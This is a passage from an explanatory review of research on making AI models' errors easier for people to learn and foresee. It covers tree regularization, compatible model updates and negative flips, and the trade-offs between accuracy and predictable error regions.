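Even the shorter trees are long compared with the rules in the learning experiments. People in the Marvin game struggled with two conjunctions of two conditions, though a rule that takes 28 questions to apply may still be easy to follow on paper. Wu and colleagues got shorter paths by combining the network with a hidden Markov model, an older and more interpretable kind of sequence model, and penalizing only the network's part. In the speech task, one such hybrid had an AUC of 0.929 with a path length of 10. That path length doesn't include what a person would need to follow the hidden Markov model.

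The trees also imitate the networks imperfectly, agreeing with them on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. Someone who relied on a tree would therefore mispredict the network's output in 7% to 19% of cases, which could easily be as many as the network gets wrong. Perfect agreement is not the goal, though, because a network can make better predictions where it differs from its tree.

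### Keeping every region simple

Fitting one tree to all inputs can work poorly. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that a network can lower its average path length by giving the same answer to a whole group of patients. Their regional variant divides the inputs into groups that experts already use, such as surgical and cardiac patients, and fits a separate tree to each. The penalty then applies to the group with the most complex tree, so the network cannot offset a complex rule for one group by giving everyone in another group the same answer.

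The penalty replaces the maximum over groups with a smooth substitute that gives no weight to groups that are already simple. When the penalty was instead the sum over all groups, the model gave a single answer throughout some of them.

An artificial task illustrates the regional penalty. The correct answer depends on five rectangles set side by side, some slightly higher than others. Training used only 250 points, some with wrong labels. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), which covers the same demonstration, reports a test set of 5,000 points. Without a penalty, the network was 83.0% accurate, with an average path length of 17.9. The single-tree penalty gave 84.5% accuracy and a path length of 6.3, and the regional penalty gave 93.1% and 8.2. Part of the regional penalty's gain comes from the developer specifying the boundaries between the rectangles,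 which the other methods were not given.

With one surrogate for each group, small changes in the network could greatly change the tree for one group. To keep training stable, the researchers had to fit the trees with a fixed random seed, prune them, keep the learning rate low, and create extra training examples for the surrogates by blending recent sets of weights. Blending cut the surrogates' average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. The researchers also tried methods that need no surrogate, such as estimating the gradient from small perturbations, but these took too much computation or stopped improving before reaching a good solution.

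### Simple outputs can hide complicated errors

Tree regularization simplifies a model's predictions, but the region where the model errs can still be complicated. Suppose a hospital's patients are old or young, have high or low blood pressure, and either have diabetes or don't, with all eight combinations equally common. Patients come back within 30 days exactly when they have at least two of old age, high blood pressure and diabetes.

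The "age" model predicts that every old patient will come back and nobody else will. The "two-step" model uses age for patients with diabetes and blood pressure for everyone else. Each is wrong about two of the eight kinds of patient, so both are 75% accurate.

| Model | Path length of its outputs | Where it is wrong | Path length of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Old patients with low blood pressure and no diabetes; young patients with high blood pressure and diabetes | 2.5 |
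| Two-step | 2 | Young patients with high blood pressure | 1.5 |

Tree regularization would favour the age model, whose outputs can be predicted with one question. But a doctor would find the two-step model's failures much easier to learn, because they all occur when the same two conditions hold.

The shape of an error region depends on the correct answers as well as on the model's outputs. A model with simple outputs will have a fairly simple error region if the correct answers also follow a simple pattern. If the correct answers follow a complicated pattern, a model can have a simple error region only by reproducing that pattern everywhere outside the region.

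A simple model's rules can still help an expert reason about where it is wrong. Wu and colleagues showed their sepsis trees to a clinical expert, who found the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others whose organs were failing. These predictions looked wrong and led to ideas about what the data had left out. This kind of inspection requires an expert who already knows roughly what the right answers are.

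To penalize the error boundary, a developer could keep the algorithm but fit the tree in the second step to right-or-wrong marks instead of outputs. The developer would have to allow branches with fewer examples. Wu and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples at the end of each branch in the medical tasks and 5,000 in the speech task, so a small error region could disappear from the tree. The surrogate's task would also be harder, because a tree fitted to 100 errors can change shape when a few of them move. Language models would need a different approach, because the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as input. They have billions of weights, while the penalized networks in these tests had at most about 55,000.

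### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer can avoid the gradient problem by training many models in the ordinary way and comparing their errors afterwards. Developers often already produce several models of similar accuracy when they try out different training settings. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the least stochastic error boundary. They add that the right choice depends on the tools users have. A slightly more complex boundary may be acceptable if a user has a scratchpad that records and summarizes the errors seen so far.

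Decision trees could be used to rank candidate models in this comparison. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, whose earlier work Bansal and colleagues cite, already used them to predict and display a model's errors so that developers could debug it.

Selection works only if the candidates fail in different places. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, show how to build a varied collection, although their aim was to find models that are easy to follow. For each of three datasets, they trained 500 decision trees with randomly chosen settings and kept those above an accuracy threshold. For a fourth, on types of forest cover, they trained 250 neural networks, up to four at a time, and pushed the networks trained together to rely on different features of the input. Such networks should also tend to make different mistakes, though Lage and colleagues did not test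 this.

This method can find a simple error region only if one of the candidate models already has one, and errors caused by noise in the outcome will appear in every candidate. Among 250 models with 100 errors each, some will also seem to have a simple error region by chance, so the developer should check the selected model on new cases.

### Constraints in place of penalties

With a penalty, the developer chooses λ and finds out afterwards how simple the boundary is. The developer can instead use a constraint, which means setting a limit first, such as "all errors must fit one conjunction of two conditions", and looking for the most accurate model that satisfies it. This suits cases where the developer knows how much users can remember. If outcomes are noisy, the limit would have to allow some exceptions, or no useful model might satisfy it.

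The closest worked example comes from models that hand some cases to a person. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) train a classifier together with a *rejector*, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer each case. In the basic version, both are linear, so a flat boundary separates the cases the person handles from the rest.

Even this simple version is hard to solve. Mozannar and colleagues proved that when a perfect classifier and rejector exist, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The proof does not cover error regions, but finding a model and a simple region for its errors is a similar joint search, so it may be just as hard in the worst case.

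Integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, can solve the task exactly for problems of moderate size. In one test on 1,000 artificial cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. On new cases, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. A new loss function that works with gradient descent, and therefore with larger problems, had an error rate of 17.8%.

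Mozannar and colleagues can add any linear constraint to their integer program, such as a limit on how many cases the person receives. The program already has a variable for each case that equals 1 if the classifier is wrong, so a developer could add a constraint that every error must fall on one side of a flat boundary, with a limited number of exceptions. The paper instead simplifies the region where the model defers, which the user doesn't need to learn because the system announces each deferral.

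The new loss function also suggests a way to train without a surrogate. It does not penalize the classifier for failing on a case that the person gets right, as long as the rejector hands that case over. The classifier may therefore become very inaccurate on the cases handed over, which concentrates its errors on one side of the boundary. A developer who wanted a learnable error region could similarly choose a simple region, weight errors inside it less than errors outside, and redraw it periodically during training.

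### Optimizing what people do

Every measure of complexity is a guess about what people find hard, and the experiments in the previous section showed that counting conditions is only a rough guess. The alternative is to optimize people's performance directly.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, use a statistical model of the person. In their setting, an expert makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides whether to change it. If *p* is the estimated chance that the expert accepts advice that contradicts the first decision, the expected loss from giving it is

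*p* × (loss if the advice is followed) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if the first decision stands) + α,

where α is the cost of the expert's time in considering the disagreement. Their method, TeamRules, builds an adviser from "if–then" rules. It starts with no rules, then repeatedly tries adding, removing or replacing one, and mostly keeps changes that reduce the team's total loss. The search accepts some harmful changes early on so that it doesn't get stuck. Since it only compares totals, it needs no gradient, and a developer could add the complexity of the error boundary to the total without making it smooth.

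TeamRules withholds advice when it expects the advice to do more harm than good. The researchers tested it on real data with simulated human behaviour. But its estimate of *p* depends only on how confident the expert and the adviser are. The simulated expert does not learn over time where the adviser fails, so training does not reward an adviser for making its mistakes easy to foresee. The method would favour learnable errors only if its model of the person included learning.

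Lage and colleagues used tests on people to search for models that are accurate and easy to follow. They measured how easy a model was to follow by how quickly people could work out its prediction from a diagram of it. Since testing hundreds of models on people would cost too much, they tested one, used a statistical method to estimate how the untested ones would do, and chose the next from those estimates. They ran this for ten rounds on each of two datasets, with machine-learning researchers as participants.

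Response times fell over the rounds, to about the same level as for the best models chosen by standard measures of simplicity. Practice explains little of this, because a person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. The search ended with a tree that had few questions and short paths for mushroom data, and one that used few different features for census data. In simulations, a model that was best by one measure of simplicity could rank far down by another. Measuring the right quality on a few examples could also work better than measuring the wrong one precisely. A developer who penalizes the number of conditions in an error region may therefore be optimizing the wrong thing, and should at least check the result with some users.

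Lage and colleagues note that their procedure could use another task, such as detecting errors or making decisions with the model's help. The score could be what people earn in something like the Marvin game, but measuring that would take much longer. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study answered eight questions per model with the diagram in front of them, while the worker who learned about small circles needed more than 45 rounds to learn a single error region. What people learned about one model could also confuse them about the next, so each model might need new participants. But in a pilot study on Mechanical Turk, Lage and colleagues found that people differed too much for this kind of search to be worthwhile. They got more consistent results from a small group who worked through all the models in a run, and they recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model.

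## Keeping error regions stable when a model is updated

A user may need dozens of rounds to learn where a model fails, and that knowledge can become wrong when the developer replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate readmission model and learns over a year to trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then installs a 98% accurate version that makes mistakes on elderly patients. The new model makes fewer than half as many mistakes overall, but the doctor may miss them because she no longer checks its advice about these patients.

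### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to what users have learned about a model. An update is compatible with one user's mental model if the new model is right wherever the user trusts the old model and the old model is right. Developers with many users cannot track what each of them believes, so the *compatibility score* counts every input that the old model gets right:

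C(h₁, h₂) = inputs that both models get right ÷ inputs that the old model gets right,

where h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one. An update that adds no new errors scores 1.

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the payoffs are those of the Marvin game. The user knows the old model's error region exactly, so they override the model on 20 of every 100 inputs and accept its output on the other 80. The table shows what they earn if they keep this rule after the update.

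| Where the 10 remaining errors fall | Compatibility score | Cents per round, old rule | Cents per round after learning the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inside the old error region | 1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 inside, 8 outside | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| All outside | 0.875 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

With the least compatible update, the model makes half as many errors, but a user who still follows the old rule earns 1.2 cents per round instead of 3.2. Accepting everything would earn 2 cents. After relearning, the user earns only 0.4 cents more per round than before the update, so it takes five of these rounds to recover the 2 cents lost in each round under the old rule.

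The score can also look better than it is. Here it cannot fall below 0.875, even if all 10 of the 90% accurate model's errors are on cases the old model got right. A score of 0.9 is therefore close to the worst possible.

Even the fully compatible update brings no benefit until the user discovers that the model now succeeds on half of the inputs they override.

### The dissonance penalty

To favour compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues add a term called *dissonance* to the training loss:

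L_c = L + λ · D, where D = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂).

L is the ordinary loss and y is the correct answer. The factor 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old model is right about x and 0 otherwise. The training objective therefore penalizes an error 1 + λ times as much when the old model got the input right as when it got it wrong.

This penalty avoids the gradient problem that makes the complexity of an error boundary hard to penalize. The old model is fixed, so the developer can mark its correct answers once, and the rest of the formula is a loss already used to train networks.

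Bansal and colleagues also tried two variants. *Imitation* dissonance, L(x, h₁, h₂), penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities on any input, so it encourages the new model to copy the old model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Strict imitation* applies the same penalty only where the old model is right.

### Tests with players and with data

In the user experiment, Mechanical Turk workers played 150 rounds of the Marvin game, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For the other two, it went from two conditions to three. In the compatible group, the new error region lay inside the old one, for example shrinking from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square". In the incompatible group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. If all of Marvin's errors were new, a worker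 who kept the old rule would earn 0.2 cents a round instead of 3.2.

Compatible updates raised workers' scores. Workers who received the incompatible update scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to learn a new error region. The formulas for both new regions had three conditions, so their length does not explain the difference between the two updates. But the game ended 75 rounds after the update, and in a longer game, the model's higher accuracy might have made up for the points workers lost while learning the new region.

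The researchers then used real data to check whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Task | Type of model | AUC, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
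| Will a borrower fail to repay? | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60% of the inputs that the old one got right, so its accuracy cannot have been high. For example, if the old model was right 70% of the time, the new one must have been wrong on at least 42% of all inputs. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so it can rise while the yes-or-no predictions get worse. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect poor predictions in general, not just errors moving to different inputs.

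Bansal and colleagues added the dissonance penalty, varied λ, and found a trade-off between AUC and compatibility. For logistic regression, the first half of the curve was fairly flat, so a developer could gain some compatibility with little loss of AUC. Further gains, over the second half, lowered AUC noticeably more. The original dissonance did best on all three tasks. The imitation variants did worse because they copied probabilities from a weaker and less well-calibrated model.

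No worker in these tests used a model trained with the penalty, so the two halves of this evidence remain separate.

### Negative flips

Later researchers mostly count *negative flips*, inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that flip this way. This rate equals the old model's accuracy × (1 − C), so it is 10% for the least compatible update in the example above.

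Retraining alone can change which inputs a model gets wrong. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would produce negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on about 5.2% of images, with no gain in accuracy.

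The researchers tested several remedies by training the same kind of network twice, on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

| Training method | ImageNet: new model's error rate | ImageNet: negative flips | iNaturalist: new model's error rate | iNaturalist: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| Extra weight where the old model is right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
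| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Ensembles | 26.0% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The second row has the same form as the original dissonance. It helped little on ImageNet and made things worse on iNaturalist. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a λ large enough to matter without making the network memorize its training examples. *Focal distillation* trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the inputs the old one got right.

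Imitation worked far better here than it had for Bansal and colleagues. A likely reason is that the old and new networks in this case were equally accurate, whereas Bansal and colleagues' old models had learned from only 200 examples.

Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, had the fewest flips but about 16 times as many parameters. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one reduced flips as much as averaging their outputs did, without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

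Developers can limit the number of negative flips instead of penalizing them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to models that are newly allowed to decline to answer, to limit how many correct answers they lose by abstaining.

### Compatible updates for language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, extended this work to language models, citing users' mental models as the reason. It studied the common practice of adapting a general language model to a task by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. When the general model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and the updated system can make errors on different inputs than before.

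On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. To reduce such reversals, MUSCLE continues training the new adapter on the task. For each token (a word or part of a word), it trains the adapter to match the ordinary new model if the adapter's prediction is right, and the old model if it is wrong.

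This cut negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Errors of all kinds fell by 24% and flips fell by 40%, so the higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. On school maths problems, MUSCLE reduced flips from the same update by 11%.

A weak old model has few correct answers to preserve. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the maths problems. When Phi 1.5 replaced it, MUSCLE reduced flips by 2% and lowered the new model's accuracy from 30% to 27%. For image classifiers that gain new categories, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also trains the new model to learn from both the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

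Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when a new model cannot give the right answer, it should repeat the old model's wrong one, because users may have learned to cope with that mistake. They did not test this idea or MUSCLE with users.

### Regressions in recent language models

Updated models still get many questions wrong that their predecessors answered correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of old and new open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the new models got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions the old models had answered correctly (compatibility scores of 0.71 to 0.75). Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor but still got wrong a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. On school maths problems,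 this share ranged from 3% to 24% across the pairs.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would reveal a flip before the user saw the answer. The best signal depended on the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. This raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points in one trial, made no difference in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model also got some inputs wrong that the new model got right.

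Some differences between the answers of two model versions are noise, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing only one answer per question from each model missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise.

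Qwen 3 improved on 15.3% of the questions and declined on 12.7%, although randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many declines. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved in economics and psychology. A developer could warn users about a weaker subject, but could not identify it from the average score.

Updates to commercial models vary widely in how many correct answers they turn into wrong ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested models on grading how relevant passages were to search queries, with the instructions kept fixed. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned correct grades into wrong ones for 28% of the passages, or about half of those the older model had graded correctly. (Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but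 that would lower accuracy by at most about 16 points, and it fell by over 20 from about 58%.) With a more structured grading method, the figure was 11.5%. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made only 2.3% of grades newly wrong with the simpler method, so some updates leave the error region largely in place.

Open-ended output can also change in ways that accuracy does not measure. In a small manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found changes in format and in how models handled particular tasks. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python.

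### Whether users notice an update

The harm from an incompatible update depends on how long users keep following their old rule, and they may not notice the update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to search for matches to American Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, each using an old or a new face-recognition model chosen at random. Participants were right about whether the model had changed since the previous search only 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

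The new model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. The share of correct matches that participants found in the results they saw rose only from 56% to 63%, and they were no more precise. Eight searches are too few to show how an update affects a mental model built up over months.

Announcing an update may not be enough either. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification site knew that a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one. They developed conflicting theories about how the models differed, such as which one gave more weight to hats. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

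Bansal and colleagues considered retraining users after each update, but updates may be too frequent for that and the changes too complicated to summarize. They see compatible updates as a way to reduce how much users have to relearn.

### Stability does not make a region simple

A compatible update preserves what users have learned, whether or not the error region was easy to learn. It can also make the region harder to describe. If a model fails on blue squares and an update fixes all but the small ones, the description grows from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square". If an update instead fixes half of the errors on blue squares in no particular pattern, the compatibility score is a perfect 1, but users cannot tell the remaining errors from the successes.

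The score can also penalize an update that would help users. Suppose a model is 80% accurate and its errors are scattered at random, so a player in the Marvin game cannot earn anything on average. A new model, also 80% accurate, fails on every input in one simple region that covers a fifth of all inputs, and nowhere else. A player who learns the region earns an average of 3.2 cents a round.

Of every 100 inputs, 20 fall in this region. The old model got 16 of them right, and the new model gets all 16 wrong. The compatibility score is 0.8, close to the minimum of 0.75 for two models of this accuracy. A strong dissonance penalty would therefore discourage the change, even though users had no useful knowledge of the old model's errors that the change could disrupt.

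## What predictability costs in accuracy

Making a model's errors easier to predict may also make them more frequent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors users then avoid and how serious the errors are.

### When a less accurate model is worth more

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *g* the gain from accepting a right answer and *c* the loss from accepting a wrong one. Let *q* be the share of the model's errors that the user catches, and *r* the share of its right answers that the user overrides by mistake. If overriding earns nothing, as in the Marvin game, the average value of a case is

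*a*(1 − *r*)*g* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)*c*.

The first term covers the right answers that the user accepts, and the second covers the wrong ones.

Suppose one model is 90% accurate but its errors are scattered. The user catches a fifth of them and never overrides a right answer. Another model is 85% accurate and has a simple error region, so the user catches nine-tenths of its errors and overrides 2% of its right answers. With the game's payoffs of 4 and 16 cents, the two models are worth

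0.90 × 4 − 0.10 × 0.8 × 16 = 2.32 cents and

0.85 × 0.98 × 4 − 0.15 × 0.1 × 16 = 3.09 cents.

In every 100 cases, the user of the predictable but less accurate model accepts 6.7 fewer right answers and 6.5 fewer wrong ones. That model is therefore better if the cost of a wrong answer (*c*) is at least slightly higher than the gain from a right one (*g*). When *g* is 4 cents, the two models break even at a *c* of about 4.1 cents.

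| Loss from a wrong answer, cents | 90% accurate, scattered errors | 85% accurate, simple error region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 2.73 |

With the game's stakes, the predictable model's accuracy could fall to 71% before it became the worse choice, as long as *q* and *r* stayed the same. Alternatively, the model with scattered errors would match the predictable model if its own accuracy rose to almost 95%.

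Overriding may also cost something, because the user has to do the work. Users override about 15 cases in 100 with the predictable model, compared with 2 with the more accurate one. If each override cost more than about 5.8 cents, the more accurate model would be better.

The user also has to learn the error region before predictability helps. Someone who accepts everything from the 85% model earns 1 cent a round, 1.32 cents less than with the other model. After learning the region, they earn 0.77 cents a round more than with the other model. It therefore takes about 1.7 rounds after learning to make up for each round before it, so predictability is worth more to a regular user than to an occasional one.

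Bansal and colleagues recommended that developers make this kind of comparison when choosing between an accurate model and a slightly less accurate one whose errors are easier to predict. They expected that the gain in predictability would often outweigh a negligible loss of accuracy, but they did not measure such a case. The values of *q* and *r* above are also assumptions.

### What happened when researchers gave up some accuracy

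The clearest evidence in favour of giving up some accuracy for predictability comes from an experiment with confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2025), in a paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to watch moving dots for three seconds and name the most common of four colours. An AI then gave its answer and a confidence score, and participants could change their minds. They saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials.

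Participants working alone were right 55% of the time. Three of the AIs were 66% accurate, with confidence scores that ranged from useless to fairly informative, and people using them were right 67%, 69% and 73% of the time. Another AI was only 55% accurate, but its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, and people using it were right 78% of the time. People using a 66% accurate AI with equally informative confidence did no better. Participants could see the AI's confidence on every trial, so the result shows how much knowing about errors helps, but not whether people can learn an error region well enough to get the same benefit.

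In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained models to maximize the expected score of the user and model as a team instead of the model's own accuracy. They assumed that a user accepts the model's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise does the task alone. In the main setting, accepting a right answer earned 1 point and accepting a wrong one lost 1. A user working alone was always right and earned 1 point minus half a point for the effort, so it made sense to accept answers with at least 75% confidence.

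This worked on an artificial dataset, where a linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% but the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 points per case. On four real datasets, about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the actual payoff fell for both types of model tested. On one credit dataset, accuracy dropped from 73% to 48% because the linear model learned to be uncertain about everything. The user then did every case alone and earned 0.5 points, compared with 0.575 with the accurate model.

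Part of the problem was the training objective, which gave more credit for a right answer at 95% confidence than for one at 80%, although a user who accepts either gets the same payoff. The researchers therefore made two-feature versions of the datasets and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the highest actual payoff. On the real datasets, the change in payoff on new cases ranged from −0.016 to +0.007, so there was little to gain even with a better search.

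In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, higher stakes mostly reduced the expected gains from this kind of training, the opposite of what happens in the table above. The results differ because users in the table keep accepting most of the accurate model's errors however high the stakes, while the simulated users accepted fewer answers as the stakes rose and did more of the work themselves. This left less for a better model to improve.

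Neither study trained a model to have a simple error region, so the loss in accuracy from doing so remains unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from tree regularization and compatible updates, where mild penalties reduced accuracy slightly and strong ones reduced it much more.

### Why the cost may be nil

A developer may not have to give up any accuracy to get a more predictable model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Ordinary training then produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. The researchers found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Sometimes changing only the random seed produced models that behaved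 differently on tests for particular weaknesses.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of equally accurate models that fail in different places. Each case has two yes-or-no features, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. No linear model can get all four combinations right, but four different linear models are each 75% accurate, and each fails on a different combination. A developer could choose the one whose failures users would find easiest to recognize, without losing accuracy.

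Marx and colleagues then measured how much predictions could change on real data. For the COMPAS dataset, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people. Because there are only two possible predictions, one of the models must be wrong whenever they disagree. The less accurate model therefore corrected roughly 8 of the best model's errors per 100 people and made roughly 9 new ones.

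They also proved that the share of changed predictions cannot exceed the accuracy given up plus twice the best model's error rate. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and the developer accepts one more percentage point of error, at most 21% of predictions can change. The limit is lower when the best model is more accurate, but it would still allow every error to move to a different input.

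Researchers call the set of almost equally accurate models the *Rashomon set*. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Intuitively, simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones, so if enough complicated models are accurate, a simple one will be too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well.

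Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this removes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. In Rudin's work on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could understand the simpler model and point out problems in the data, which helped improve accuracy. Rudin does not extend the argument to images and language, where the input usually determines the right answer and very complex networks do best.

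These results are about simple models, not simple error regions. Noise makes the Rashomon set larger, but it also causes errors that no choice of model can gather into a clean region. Errors on images and language could in principle form cleaner regions, but the case for getting simplicity without losing accuracy is weakest there.

Underspecification also creates a risk for a developer who picks a model for its simple error region, because the region may look simple on held-out data but change when the model is used on different cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that ordinary evaluation does not guarantee, and a learnable error region is one such behaviour.

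### Simpler descriptions leave more exceptions

When a more parsimonious error boundary is also more stochastic, the stakes determine which property matters more.

Suppose a model recommends one of several doses of a drug and is wrong for 15 of every 100 patients. It is wrong for all nine old patients with high blood pressure and all six old patients with diabetes, and no patient is in both groups. It is right for the other 10 old patients and for everyone younger. A doctor could follow this full rule or one of two shorter ones.

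| The doctor overrides | Errors caught | Right answers overridden | Value if *c* = 16 | Value if *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old patients with high blood pressure or diabetes | 15 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Old patients with high blood pressure | 9 of 15 | 0 of 85 | 2.44 | 3.16 |
| All old patients | 15 of 15 | 10 of 85 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The third rule has only one condition but flags 10 correct recommendations. It is better than the second rule when errors do a lot of harm and worse when they do little. The comparison depends on the 16 old patients without high blood pressure. The model is wrong about six of them, or 37.5%. Overriding the model for a group is worthwhile when its error rate there is above the break-even point, *g* ÷ (*g* + *c*), which is 20% when errors do a lot of harm and 50% when they do little.

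A developer could also retrain the model to fail on all the old patients and nobody else. Its error region would then be as simple and clean as possible, but its accuracy would fall from 85% to 75%. A doctor who overrides it for all old patients would earn 3 cents per case, the same as with the original model. The extra errors therefore don't help a doctor who already knows the rule, and they harm any patient whose doctor doesn't. They could help only by making the pattern easier to discover, and the developer could instead tell doctors the rule without adding any errors.

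### Errors that people can foresee but not correct

Most users have no "Compute" button, so it matters whether the model fails on cases that they can handle.

Suppose 80 of every 100 cases are routine and 20 are hard, and a doctor choosing among several doses is right in 95% of the routine cases and half of the hard ones, or 86% overall. Two models are each 85% accurate, but one makes all its errors on hard cases and the other on routine cases. If the doctor knows exactly which cases each model gets wrong and overrides it there, the final decisions are right 92.5% of the time with the first model and 99.25% with the second. The two models are equally accurate and equally predictable, but the doctor can correct far more of the second one's errors.

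The second model will get some routine cases wrong, and people may stop listening to it because they expect a good adviser to get those right. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) turns this into a model of behaviour in which people ignore the AI when they feel confident about a case and, when they are unsure, follow it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the cases where they are confident.

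For example, suppose an AI is right in 80% of the cases where a person is unsure, and the person alone would be right in 40%. If the AI agrees with the person in 90% of the cases where the person is confident, the person's accuracy in the unsure cases is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If it agrees in only 60% of the confident cases, their accuracy in the unsure cases falls to 64%, although the AI's advice there is just as good.

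Amin and colleagues conclude that one model often cannot be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them, so they train two. The *aligned* model learns to match people's judgments where they are confident, and the *complementary* model learns to give right answers where people are not confident. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. The researchers prove a lower bound on the gain over a single model. This bound is higher when the two models differ more, when confident people are more often right, and when the two kinds of case are about equally common. The proof assumes a well-behaved training loss with a single minimum, and the researchers only argue informally that the result carries over to their full model of behaviour.

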